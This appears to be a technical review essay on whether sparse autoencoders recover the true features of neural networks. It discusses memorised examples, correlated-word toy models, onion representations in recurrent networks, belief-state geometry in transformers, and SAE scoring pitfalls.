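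The closest experiment is in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), which trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into arcs, one per latent, and the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs did not divide the space like this. The hidden vectors of the memorised examples all have the same length, so they resemble the circle more closely than the points at varying distances.

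*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) reports latents that resembled training examples in a different setting, SAEs trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the very wide and sparse ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those with fewer latents and a higher L0 had latents for pen strokes. The paper describes the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every activation vector, as similar to looking up the nearest known example.

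Those SAEs took the images directly as input, so they must have done the memorising themselves. An SAE trained on a toy model's hidden vectors could do the same. If it has T latents and T training vectors, it can reach the L1 minimum with one latent per vector, whatever network produced them. Finding latents that match examples is therefore weak evidence that the toy model memorised anything.

Fresh inputs would make a better test. Suppose the toy model has memorised 100 examples, as in the construction above. A new input contains, on average, about one feature that appeared in training, and that feature's column usually lies along a memorised example. Many of the new hidden vectors would therefore still point in the same 100 directions, even though the SAE's training data would include none of the original examples.

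The usual recovery scores could hide all of this. With 100 memorised examples, the 906 features that appeared once have columns parallel to the hidden vectors of their examples, so 100 latents would match 906 features with a cosine of 1. Parallel columns would cause this even in a wider model, where chance matches are rare. Comparing activations on the training set would not help, because each latent is active on the same example as its features. On fresh inputs, the correlation between a feature's value and the component of h along its example's hidden vector would typically be only about 0.3, because that component also depends on the example's other nine features.

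### Ten thousand features or one hundred

In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that storing examples is "more memorizing, less generalizing" than storing input features. He noted that the data can validly be described either as 10,000 sparse features, one for each input coordinate, or as T sparse features, each present in a single example. A matrix M, whose columns are the examples, converts the second description into the first. Because the toy model uses the same weights to encode and decode, it can work in the second description only if the transpose of M undoes this conversion. This requires the examples to be perpendicular and have length 1, which is nearly true in the experiment.

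The training data can be described with n underlying features or with one feature for each of the T examples. The reader argued that a network cannot determine which description matches the process that generated the data. When T is smaller than n, the second description fits the data equally well with fewer features. It shares no information between examples, but in a small dataset the first shares hardly any either, because most features appear in at most one example.

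One of the researchers replied that the input features do generalise in this experiment and give a lower test loss. He conceded that, given the network's training data, it is very reasonable to hypothesise that the examples are the features, and that another process might produce similar small datasets but different new data.

Behaviour on new data therefore shows which description matches the generating process, but not necessarily which one the network uses. The readout is more informative about that. Its outputs are the 10,000 input coordinates, but this does not by itself favour the first description, because in the memorising construction all the features that appear only in example t have parallel columns. Moving h along their shared direction changes their outputs together, in fixed proportions, and no change to h can affect just one of them.

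An input with a single active feature gives further evidence of whether the model stores features or whole examples. Suppose a model has memorised 30 examples, and a feature had the value 0.3 in one of them. If this feature appears alone with the value 1, the bias cancels its effect and the model returns zero for every feature. If we raise the value to 4, far outside the training range, the model returns all the features of the memorised example in their original proportions. A model that had stored the feature separately would return only that feature. So the reader was right that the examples are a legitimate set of features, and when the model memorises, they are also the features it represents.

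### Examples and features in the same model

The researcher also defended the small-data setting as relevant to language models. He thought many of their features occur less than once in ten million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), and that repeated passages have much the same effect as a small dataset.

When Jermyn trained the toy model on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, the model stored the repeated example alongside four generating features and dropped the fifth feature. With more than five repeated examples, it stored five of them and no generating features.

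He estimated how many times an example must be repeated for a model to memorise it by comparing the benefit of memorising an example with that of learning a feature. Learning a feature reduces the error on all T(1 − S) examples that contain it. Memorising an example that appears R times reduces the error on its n(1 − S) active features each time it appears. The two benefits are equal when R = T/n, whatever the sparsity. In his experiments, the threshold was close to 0.4T/n at larger values of T/n and above T/n at smaller values.

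A toy model can therefore represent a mixture of generating features and training examples. If an SAE found all five directions in Jermyn's first model, scoring it against the generating features would mark four as correct and the fifth as an error, even though the toy model had stored it.

Olah looked for memorised examples in a slightly more realistic network, with 512 hidden units, that classified MNIST digits. For each training image, he searched for the direction that gave the image the largest share of a dimension. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be strange-looking digits. He was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive. An odd digit could also produce an unusual hidden vector in a network that had never seen it, so these images still need to be compared with equally odd digits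 left out of training.

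## A toy model trained on correlated words

In most of the toy models so far, each feature was active or inactive independently of the others. Words in real text are correlated, so a passage that contains "Lennon" is likely to also contain "Beatles". Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on words from Wikipedia and found that correlated features can help reconstruct one another. The model then stores related words in overlapping directions, so it is unclear whether it represents the words or the subjects that connect them.

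### Wikipedia passages as inputs

Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. They turned each run of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a vector x with 10,000 entries. Entry i is 1 if word i appears anywhere in the passage and 0 if it doesn't. This is called a bag-of-words vector because it ignores word order. They used 1,621,198 vectors for training and 180,133 for validation.

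The toy model has the same equations as before, and every word has the same importance. Prieto and colleagues trained it at several widths, including 200, 800 and 1,000 hidden dimensions. They also trained versions without the ReLU for comparison.

The 10,000 words are the generating features in the sense used so far, because they are the coordinates of x. The data have no coordinate for the subject of a passage, although the subject is a large part of why its words occur together.

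### How interference can improve a reconstruction

Before the bias and the ReLU, output i is the sum of a signal, ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ, and the interference, Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ. If the features are sparse and independent, the interference is independent of xᵢ, and the model can at best suppress it. But if other words predict word i, their contributions to the interference can bring output i closer to xᵢ.

This works perfectly when the data have rank m or less, meaning that all the inputs lie in a single subspace of at most m dimensions. Let P be the projector onto the data's top m principal components, which span this subspace. P maps any vector to the nearest point in that subspace.

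1. P has rank at most m, so there is a matrix W with m rows for which WᵀW = P.
2. An input x that already lies in the subspace is its own nearest point, so Px = x. With zero biases, the model therefore returns x exactly. The ReLU changes nothing because x has no negative entries.
3. The diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ is ‖wᵢ‖², so the signal is ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ. Since the whole output is xᵢ, the interference must be (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

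If a word's column has a squared length of 0.2, for example, the word supplies 20% of its own output and the other words supply the remaining 80%. Prieto and colleagues call this contribution from other words constructive interference.

This solution also needs much smaller weights. The squared entries of W add up to the trace of WᵀW, which is m when WᵀW is a projector onto m dimensions. The usual solution, in which the ReLU filters out interference, needs a column of length about 1 for every stored feature, so its total is about d, the number of features. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and about 10,000. Weight decay therefore favours the projector. A narrow hidden layer does too, because it widens the gap between m and d and makes the columns overlap more, which leaves more interference for the ReLU to filter out.

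Real text is only approximately low-rank. A linear model with m dimensions leaves an error equal to the variance outside the top m principal components, and this error can produce false outputs for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these outputs, so the two mechanisms can operate together. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete theory of when each dominates.

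### Twelve months in a ring

They first tested the idea on synthetic data with 12 features, one for each month. To generate an input, they picked a month, added a little noise to its position on a circle, and then switched each month on at random, with a higher probability for months near that position. With the default settings in their appendix, about four months are active on average, mostly neighbours.

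With two hidden dimensions, the projector solution places the 12 columns evenly around a circle. Each column has length 0.41, and the dot product of two columns is one-sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. If the data were exactly rank two, one-sixth of a month's output would come from its own input and five-sixths from the other months. The data are only approximately rank two because of the independent random draws.

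| Hidden dimensions | Arrangement in the ReLU model |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A ring, as in the model without a ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs |
| 12 | Nearly perpendicular columns |

Six dimensions can hold 12 features as six pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. This works well for months that seldom occur together. The model then relies on the ReLU to remove interference instead of using it.

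The same 12 features generate the data at every width, but how well the readout separates them depends on the width. In the two-dimensional ring, moving h in the direction of January's column raises February's output 87% as much as January's, so no change to h can affect January alone. With six opposite pairs, moving h in that direction from zero raises only January's output. The narrow model therefore represents something closer to the time of year, while the wider one represents individual months.

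### Clusters and circles in real text

On the Wikipedia data, Prieto and colleagues plotted the columns of W with UMAP, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions, designed to keep neighbours together. At a width of 200, related words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 but returned with weight decay, as the argument about weight size predicts. Two other plotting methods also showed clusters. This evidence is visual, and a language model assigned the categories used to colour the words, though the researchers checked them by hand.

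The researchers plotted the first two principal components of the months' columns in a model with 1,000 dimensions, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. The month entries of the original data gave the same circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they usually appear. They found similar structure in a two-layer transformer trained to output which words had appeared so far in its input.

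The months can form a circle in such a plot even if their columns span more than two dimensions. Suppose the 12 columns have length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0.05 times the cosine of the angle between them on the calendar. Neighbouring months would then be 87.5 degrees apart, almost perpendicular, but the columns would still form a perfect circle when plotted on their first two principal components. Those components would account for only about a fifth of the columns' total squared length. In the Wikipedia models, the months became nearly perpendicular as the width increased, while Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept an ordered arrangement at larger widths. An SAE might therefore find a separate direction for each month even when a plot of the columns shows a circle.

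### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions. Each feature in a set must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can reach this accuracy, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear decoder can. The sparse opposite pair discussed earlier is in nonlinear superposition.

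A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and none of the columns were exactly perpendicular, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. However, nearly perpendicular columns would also meet it, even if interference contributed almost nothing. These results show that a linear map can decode the months, but we would need other evidence that the months help to reconstruct one another.

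In the model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably met neither definition.

The word "Beatles" provides the clearest evidence of constructive interference. When it was the only word in the input, the model returned almost nothing for it, but on real passages the model reconstructed it with an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the model reconstructed it better than when it appeared alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false output.

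The output is therefore positive only when the word and its context occur together. Suppose the bias is −0.4, and the word and the related words each contribute 0.4. The output is then 0 with either contribution alone and 0.4 with both. Intervening on isolated words would suggest that the model had dropped "Beatles", even though removing the word from a passage about the band would change the output.

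### Presence and value

A ring can also arise for reasons unrelated to which inputs occur together. Prieto and colleagues call a feature *presence-coding* if it is a binary variable, such as whether a token is the word "cat", that a linear classifier can read from the hidden vector. A *value-coding* feature is a real number, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, that a linear map can read from the hidden vector.

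To show value-coding, they trained a network on pairs of uncorrelated US cities to give the compass direction between them. A linear probe read the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22.4%. The map-like arrangement came from the task, since the inputs had no correlations that could have produced it.

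Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two cases apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This test is about where an arrangement comes from, but a hidden vector can fit both definitions. In the two-dimensional ring of months, the hidden vector h points roughly towards the position from which the researchers generated the input. A linear map can therefore recover the cosine and sine of that position from h, so these are value-coding features even though the ring came from correlations.

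### Three words that always occur together

A smaller example shows what this could mean for an SAE. Suppose three words are either all present or all absent, and the toy model has one hidden dimension. With zero biases, it reconstructs them exactly only if all three columns are equal, with a length of 1/√3, or 0.577. When the words appear, h is 3 × 0.577 = 1.732, and each output is 0.577 × 1.732 = 1. Each word supplies a third of its own output, and the other two supply the rest. (Negative biases allow other exact solutions, but they need larger weights, so weight decay favours this one.)

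An SAE trained on h receives either zero or 1.732. It needs only one latent, which is active when the three words occur, so we can call it a topic latent. Its cosine similarity with each of the three columns is 1, so if we score each word by its maximum cosine similarity, the SAE appears to have recovered all three.

In one dimension, any latent would match a column in this way, apart from its sign. But the problem remains if the three words share one direction in a model with hundreds of dimensions, where chance matches are rare. Comparing this network with one that gives each word its own column of length 1, perpendicular to the others, shows what the score misses. Both networks reconstruct the training data exactly.

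| | Shared column | Perpendicular columns |
|---|---|---|
| Length of h when the words occur | 1.732 | 1.732 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 3 |
| Outputs if only the first word is present | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cosine of the topic latent with each column | 1 | 0.577 |
| Words recovered at a threshold of 0.90 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The SAE receives the same data from both networks, apart from a rotation, so it learns the same latent. The score is perfect for the network that has merged the words and zero for the one that can process them separately. Matching activations wouldn't help either, because the latent is perfectly correlated with all three words on the training data for both networks.

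One possible fix is to let each latent count for only one feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a score that pairs latents with true directions one to one and averages the cosines of the pairs. But an SAE with a single latent has only one pair, so the average is still 1 unless the two unmatched words count as zero. An SAE could also split the activation among three identical latents without increasing the L1 penalty, which would give all three words a match. To detect the merger, a researcher has to check whether the columns of W coincide.

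The words don't have to occur together every time. Suppose a topic is present in 5% of inputs, and each of its three words appears independently in 90% of those inputs and nowhere else. If the three columns are still equal, h shows only how many of the words are present, so the best estimate for each word is that number divided by three, which has an R² of 0.93. If the required R² is 0.9, all three words are in linear superposition, although h doesn't show which word is missing when only two are present. The topic's presence can be predicted from h with an R² of 0.999. If the required R² were 0.5, the words would be in linear superposition even if each appeared in only 26% of the topic's inputs.

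### What follows for sparse autoencoders

Prieto and colleagues did not train SAEs on these models, though they suggest using their setting as an SAE benchmark in future work. The claims about what an SAE would learn from these hidden vectors are therefore inferences from theory and experiments that used other data.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that two features cannot be disentangled if they always occur together in the data. When features do sometimes occur apart, the paper gives a reason to expect separate latents. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree alone, they would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so they would have as many words as before and use more of them per description. The paper proves that under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of the underlying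 features, starting with the most common. In support, it reports that about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, trained on two text embedding models, had matches in every larger SAE tested, up to 131,072 latents.

The proof assumes that different sparse combinations of features always produce different hidden vectors. Three words with the same column violate this assumption, since the first word alone gives the same h as the second word alone. A larger SAE can't separate them, because the toy model has already discarded the difference. The theory gives more reason to expect that an SAE can separate words with distinct columns, such as the months in a wide model.

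An SAE with too few latents can also merge words that the toy model keeps apart. In *Sparse but Wrong*, such mixing came from setting L0 too low. *Feature Hedging* (2025) instead studied an SAE with one latent for two features, the second of which could occur only with the first. Reconstruction error was lowest when the latent's direction lay between the first feature and the sum of the two. A "music" latent in an SAE trained on the Wikipedia model would therefore not prove that the toy model had merged the words. Training wider SAEs and comparing their latents with the columns of W would help settle whether it had.

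### Words or topics

One reason to count words as the features is that the training loss compares 10,000 outputs with 10,000 words, and no output stands for a topic. A linear decoder can also read some of those words, such as the months, almost perfectly.

Other evidence suggests that the model represents topics. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed semantic clusters, so the model had placed them near related words even though it couldn't reconstruct them well. A cluster therefore shows that a word shares directions with its neighbours, but not that the model has stored the word itself.

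A hidden cause can also produce these arrangements without appearing in the input. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that months form a circle in word embeddings because how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. The circle survived at moderate embedding dimensions when they removed every sentence containing two months. They proved that this robustness arises when a latent variable controls the word statistics. For months, this variable could be the time of year, which also affects words such as "snow". In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalised the derivation to other symmetries, with the circle of months as one case.

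The researchers generated all 12 inputs in the synthetic months data from a position on a circle, so the hidden cause is known. The generating features could therefore be the 12 months or that position, and under the definition based on input coordinates, they are the months. For the Wikipedia data, the hidden causes include the topics that led people to write the words, and nobody has a list of those.

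Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that SAE latents are best understood as topics. They start from a standard topic model in which each document has a mixture of topics and each topic generates words with certain probabilities. They then replace the words with directions in an embedding space and show that, under some assumptions, finding the most probable mixture for an embedding means minimising the SAE loss with an L1 penalty. This supports interpreting latents as topics but doesn't rule out interpreting them as words, because a "topic" in their version is a direction with a non-negative strength, and a single word could fit that description too.

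We have to determine what the toy model represents separately for each group of words, and changing one word at a time in real passages is a better test than reading column directions alone. If removing a word lowers the outputs for a whole group in fixed proportions, as with the three equal columns, the model represents the group. If it mainly changes that word's own output, the model has stored something specific to the word, even if the readout also depends on context, as with "Beatles". Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that both cases can occur in one model, along with words that it barely reconstructs.

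The choice affects how a benchmark based on this model would score an SAE. Shi and colleagues point out that methods looking for separate directions may count the merging of correlated features as a failure. Suppose an SAE has one latent for three identical columns. If the target is a list of 10,000 words, the SAE gets either credit for all three or a penalty for missing two, depending on the matching rule. If the target is what the toy model can distinguish, that latent is one correct match.

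## Networks that do not encode each variable as one direction

The toy superposition model has a linear encoder, so every feature it stores has one fixed direction, its column of W. Most networks apply nonlinear functions before the layer a researcher studies, so the same change in an input can move h in different directions, or by different amounts, depending on the rest of the input. These networks also have no matrix W whose columns could serve as the correct answers for an SAE.

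A nonlinear encoder can still give each variable its own direction. When it doesn't, latents may match the generating features poorly because no single latent captures a variable that is present in h, because the network represents a function of the generating variables instead of the variables themselves, or because the latents describe structure in the data that the network never uses.

### Storing order by size

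In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence from memory. A recurrent network receives one token at a time and updates a single hidden vector. These networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose learned gates control how much each entry of the hidden vector changes at each step.

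Each sequence had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a start marker, the network had to output the whole sequence, and each token it produced became its next input. All the information about the sequence therefore had to pass through h, the hidden vector at the end of the sequence. The smallest network, with 48 dimensions, repeated 95% of test sequences correctly, and networks with 128 or more dimensions repeated nearly all of them.

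The generating variables are the tokens at each position. Giving every symbol at every position its own direction would require 9 × 30 = 270 directions (the paper counts 300), many more than the 48 or 64 dimensions available.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing h and checking whether the network then output the correctly edited sequence:

- If each position has its own subspace, then copying that subspace from another sequence's hidden vector should change only the token at that position. They learned a rotation of h that separated the subspaces as well as possible.
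- If the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, the same method should work with one subspace per pair.
- If a token has the same direction at every position and only its scale differs, then one can replace it by subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one's, both multiplied by a scale learned for that position.

| Hidden dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
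| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The large networks have a subspace for each position, as the linear view predicts. In the two smallest, only the scale-based edit works. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove one layer to reach the next.

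They also built a simplified version by hand, in which each token adds its vector at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Suppose the symbols A and B have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The sequence A, B, A then gives

h = A + 0.4B + 0.16A = 1.16A + 0.4B

The largest component is A, so the network outputs A. When A comes back as the next input, the network subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves 0.16A + 0.4B. B is now the largest, and subtracting 0.4B leaves only the last A. This works for any sequence as long as the factor is below 0.5, because the later tokens together can never outweigh the current one.

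The success of the scale edit does not by itself show that a network stores order by size, since the edit also works on large networks that have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate those subspaces by using different scales for different entries of h. The conclusion therefore also depends on the failure of the other two edits on small networks. That failure does not seem to come from a weak method, since the edit based on pairs worked 95% of the time on 64-dimensional networks trained without receiving their own outputs as inputs.

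Probes trained to decode the sequence led to the same conclusion. On the 64-dimensional networks, a linear probe was 1% accurate and a small nonlinear network 4%, while a probe that removed one layer at a time reached 97%. On networks of the same size trained without feedback from their outputs, the linear probe reached 89%. So networks can store the same variables in different forms, depending on how they will later read them.

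### What an SAE could find in an onion

Nobody seems to have trained an SAE on these networks. In the simplified version, an SAE with one latent for each symbol's vector would reconstruct every h exactly. For the sequence A, B, A, the A latent would have an activation of 1.16 and the B latent 0.4.

With three positions, the A latent can take eight values, from 0 to 1.56. Each value corresponds to one set of positions that contain A, so the latent carries complete information about where A occurs. But no threshold on its activation can pick out the second position alone, because the activation is 0.16 when A is only in the third position, 0.4 when A is only in the second and 1 when A is only in the first.

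No latent with a ReLU encoder can be active exactly when A is second. Such a latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. The hidden vectors for B, B, A; B, A, B; and A, B, B lie on a straight line, with B, A, B in the middle, so a latent that is inactive for the other two must also be inactive for B, A, B.

An SAE could instead have a latent for each whole sequence, but 30 symbols and nine positions give about 20 trillion full-length sequences. A cosine score would not reveal the problem, because 30 latents along the 30 symbol vectors would match perfectly even though none of them would encode where its symbol occurs.

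Trained onions are less regular than this version because each entry of h can have its own scale. They appeared only in small networks trained to repeat a sequence in order. Csordás and colleagues did not test any transformers, but they suspect that large language models could use similar encodings because these models have to store many features in relatively few dimensions.

### A probability instead of a state

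The small GRUs store the generating variables in an awkward form. With other data, a network can't store the generating variable at all because the input doesn't reveal it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this case with hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens.

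One of their generators, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state tends to persist and mostly emits its own token. The best an observer can do is to keep a probability for each state, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state. After a token x, the belief changes from η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is a row of probabilities, and entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the generator moves from state i to state j and emits x. The symbol 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. With the paper's matrices, the first few beliefs are as follows.

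| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

A token's effect on the belief depends on the tokens before it, so the belief is not a sum of one fixed contribution per token. Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal inside this triangle.

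Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A map fitted to only 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from fitting a flexible map to a known shape. The error also fell during training.

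Mess3 leaves it ambiguous whether a network tracks hidden states or computes only next-token probabilities. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659p₁, where p₁ is the probability of state 1, and the same relation holds for the other tokens and states. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief about the hidden state, so a network that predicts well has to compute equivalent information in either case.

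The second generator repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It separates beliefs from next-token predictions because many of its 36 possible beliefs imply the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs followed the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95) much more closely than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The beliefs fit well only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, so an SAE trained on one layer would not have received all the information.

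Other results make it less certain that a network computes with these beliefs. Shai and colleagues did not test how the transformer updates them, and they mention a hand-built network that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov model almost exactly matched a predictor that uses only the last eight tokens. A vector of suitable features of recent tokens could also allow a good linear fit to the belief. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found fractals in intermediate layers that are related to the optimal beliefs but distinct from them.

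Controls must also include untrained networks. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) looked for rules governing how a transformer's activations move between regions. In its easiest setting, an untrained transformer had nearly the same transition structure as a trained one. Training made a clear difference when the tokens gave less direct evidence about the states.

If the generating feature is the current hidden state, no SAE can recover it perfectly from these transformers, because h depends only on the tokens. After a single A, even the best possible guess is wrong 15% of the time. The represented variable is a function of the tokens and the generator's probabilities. *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025), which describes later work in the same research programme, also says the geometry comes from belief updating, not directly from the process that generated the data. The list of hidden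 states isn't unique either, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same token sequences. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal such model.

### SAEs trained on belief states

Suppose a layer represents the Mess3 beliefs as a triangle whose corners are at distance 1 from its centre c. Then

h = c + p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃

where the unit vectors uᵢ are 120 degrees apart. This looks like the toy superposition model with three features, and three latents along the uᵢ could return the three probabilities exactly. But the probabilities always sum to 1, so the total activation is 1 for every belief, however uncertain.

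An SAE with more latents can lower its L1 penalty by using some of them to represent particular mixtures, as it did with composed features. For example, a latent pointing at an even mixture of states 1 and 2 needs an activation of only ½.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) trained SAEs on a transformer whose tokens each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Three were versions of Mess3, and the other two had internal states that varied continuously. The transformer predicted 7.1% of tokens correctly, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

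The SAEs were TopK with 256 latents. Levinson grouped latents whose decoder directions lay in a shared low-dimensional subspace, instead of looking for one latent per hidden state. He then tested how well each group predicted the beliefs of each process. In the best setting, with k = 12, five of the six groups each matched one process.

| Process | R² of the best group |
|---|---|
| Mess3, three versions | 0.89, 0.72, 0.31 |
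| Continuous states, two versions | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.61 |

Individual latents were active over regions of the belief space. One was active near a corner of all three Mess3 triangles and near the centre of the other two shapes, so it responded to more than one process, even within its own group. Scoring each latent separately against the hidden states would have missed much of what the groups recovered. But the results come from the best of many settings in a single preprint, and the lowest R² shows that grouping doesn't always recover a belief well.

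Levinson then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, a language model whose hidden states nobody knows. For 13 candidate groups, he tested whether a position in a fitted triangle or similar shape predicted the next token better than the best single latent did. It did so in at least one of two tests for five groups, but for none of three control groups of randomly chosen latents. However, a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, while a latent supplies only one. Better prediction shows that the information is spread over several latents, but not that it is a probability distribution over hidden states. Levinson also says that the results do not confirm belief tracking.

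A transformer can represent independent hidden variables in separate subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used data with five factors, each with a three-dimensional latent space. A joint representation would need 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, but the transformer used about two for each factor, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. It therefore represented each factor in a plane rather than along a single direction. An SAE trained on such a network might separate the factors well but still split each plane among several latents.

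More realistic text gives weaker fits. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight SAE directions at each token. A random process chose the direction, staying with the current one 95% of the time and otherwise moving to a neighbour on a ring. An observer with full knowledge of the process could name the current direction 76% of the time.

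A linear map from the activations of a new transformer trained on this text predicted the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. For a transformer trained on text in which the process could jump to any direction, the R² on the same documents was 0.41, so most of the fit did not depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea did not train an SAE on the new transformer. If someone did and scored its latents against the eight directions used for steering, the latents would have to identify a direction that even the ideal observer gets wrong in a quarter of cases.

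### A curve that the network ignores

An SAE can also find structure that the network does not use. Critics of methods based only on activations, who also gave the coloured shapes example, describe a network that receives two numbers, x and y, and computes some function of them. All the data lie on a complicated curve, but the network does not use this relationship between x and y. A researcher studying the activations could find the curve and mistake it for something the network represents.

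For example, suppose the curve is a circle, h = (x, y), and later layers process x and y separately. An SAE with 24 latents could divide the circle into arcs of 15 degrees. One latent would be active around 60 degrees, at (0.5, 0.87), and another around 300 degrees, at (0.5, −0.87). The part of the network that processes x does the same thing at both points. The SAE uses different latents for them because they are far apart, not because the network divides the circle into arcs.

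The position on the circle determines both x and y, so a description in terms of position predicts every output on the data. Comparing predictions on the original data therefore cannot decide between this description and one that uses two separate numbers. The two differ when we change x and keep y fixed, which moves h off the circle. The part of the network that processes y is unaffected, as we would expect if the network used two separate numbers. The arcs give no natural description of this change.

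If the researcher made the data by choosing a point on the curve, position on the curve may well be the generating variable here. An SAE that finds the arcs then does well when judged against the generating features and poorly when judged against the features the network represents. In the GRUs and the Markov transformers, by contrast, the network does use the information in the generating variables, but in another form.

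### Five hundred latents for one hundred directions

In the critics' second curve example, the network does use the curve but divides it differently from the SAE. The curve lies in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents splits it into 500 short segments, while the network's later layers use 100 directions, which divide a few crucial segments finely and the rest of the curve coarsely.

For the comparison below, suppose the data are spread evenly along the curve and the network uses 80 of its 100 directions for one-twentieth of the curve.

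| Part of the curve | Network's directions | SAE's latents |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial 5% | 80 | 25 |
| Remaining 95% | 20 | 475 |

In the crucial part, each latent covers the range of about three of the network's directions, while elsewhere about 24 latents divide the range of a single direction. Giving the SAE the correct number of latents would not fix this, because only five of 100 evenly spread latents would fall in the crucial part, and nothing in the SAE's training favours putting more there.

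The critics say that SAEs trained on the first layer of GPT-2 Small do find a set of latents that divides up the curve encoding a token's position in the text, though they acknowledge that this curve is unusually easy to recognise. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* reports similar behaviour on synthetic doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips. In one regime, which Goodfire calls shattering, each latent responds to a single spot on the surface. Goodfire also argues that groups of latents can reveal a shape that no single latent captures. But grouping the 500 latents would recover the curve, not the network's 100 divisions of it.

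### The shapes that each type of SAE can isolate

How an SAE divides up a curve or a triangle also depends on its encoder. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) define a latent's receptive field as the set of hidden vectors on which it is active, and use it to work out which concepts each type of encoder can isolate.

| SAE type | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
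|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | In wedges around certain directions | Those that differ in angle and need equally many latents |
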